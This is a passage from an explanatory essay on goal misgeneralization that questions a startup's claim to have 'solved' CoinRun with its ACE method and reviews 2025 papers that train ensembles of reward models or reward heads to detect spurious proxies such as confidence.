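The 2023 paper calls ACE proprietary and doesn't give its loss, so other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment from the paper alone. Daniels and colleagues published a loss for ACE in 2025, but they tested it on classifiers, not on CoinRun. The claim therefore depends on the company's own account of one game. The agent also misses more than a quarter of the coins, so "solved" is too strong.

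Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported the result for Fortune as a claim that still had to hold up in real-world testing. He wrote that ACE checks which objective best explains the new data. In the published experiment, however, a person chose the objective, and the new levels contained no rewards that could have shown which one was correct. Armstrong and colleagues expect later versions to choose automatically. Without such rewards, those versions would need some other basis for choosing coins, such as a built-in assumption about what people usually want.

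### Ensembles of reward models

Language models raise a similar problem. Developers often train them with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's comparisons to score answers. If the better answer in every comparison were both more accurate and more confident, the reward model could learn to score answers by either property. With diversification, developers would train several reward models that all fit the comparisons but disagree on new answers, such as those that are confident but wrong.

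Three papers from 2025 train sets of reward models or reward heads for related purposes. One of them, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trains ten reward heads on a frozen version of Gemma-2B and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. Each head has only 2,048 trainable weights, so it can reweight the network's features but not add new ones. If all ten heads relied on how confident a response sounds, they would agree about a confidently stated mistake, and the method would report little uncertainty.

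*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses disagreement among people to train eight reward models, so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who preferred it. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A. A single model must pick one answer, so its squared error is at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$. If six of eight models prefer A, the error is only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The eight models did learn distinct preferences. But if all annotators agreed on every comparison, one model could fit the votes perfectly by scoring confidence alone, and adding another that scores accuracy would not improve the objective.

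*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) also builds many reward heads on fixed features and adapts them to a particular user's preferences at test time. Principal component analysis finds uncorrelated directions in data without requiring each direction to fit the training comparisons by itself. Diversification does require this of every candidate, just as both CoinRun reward functions fit the original levels.
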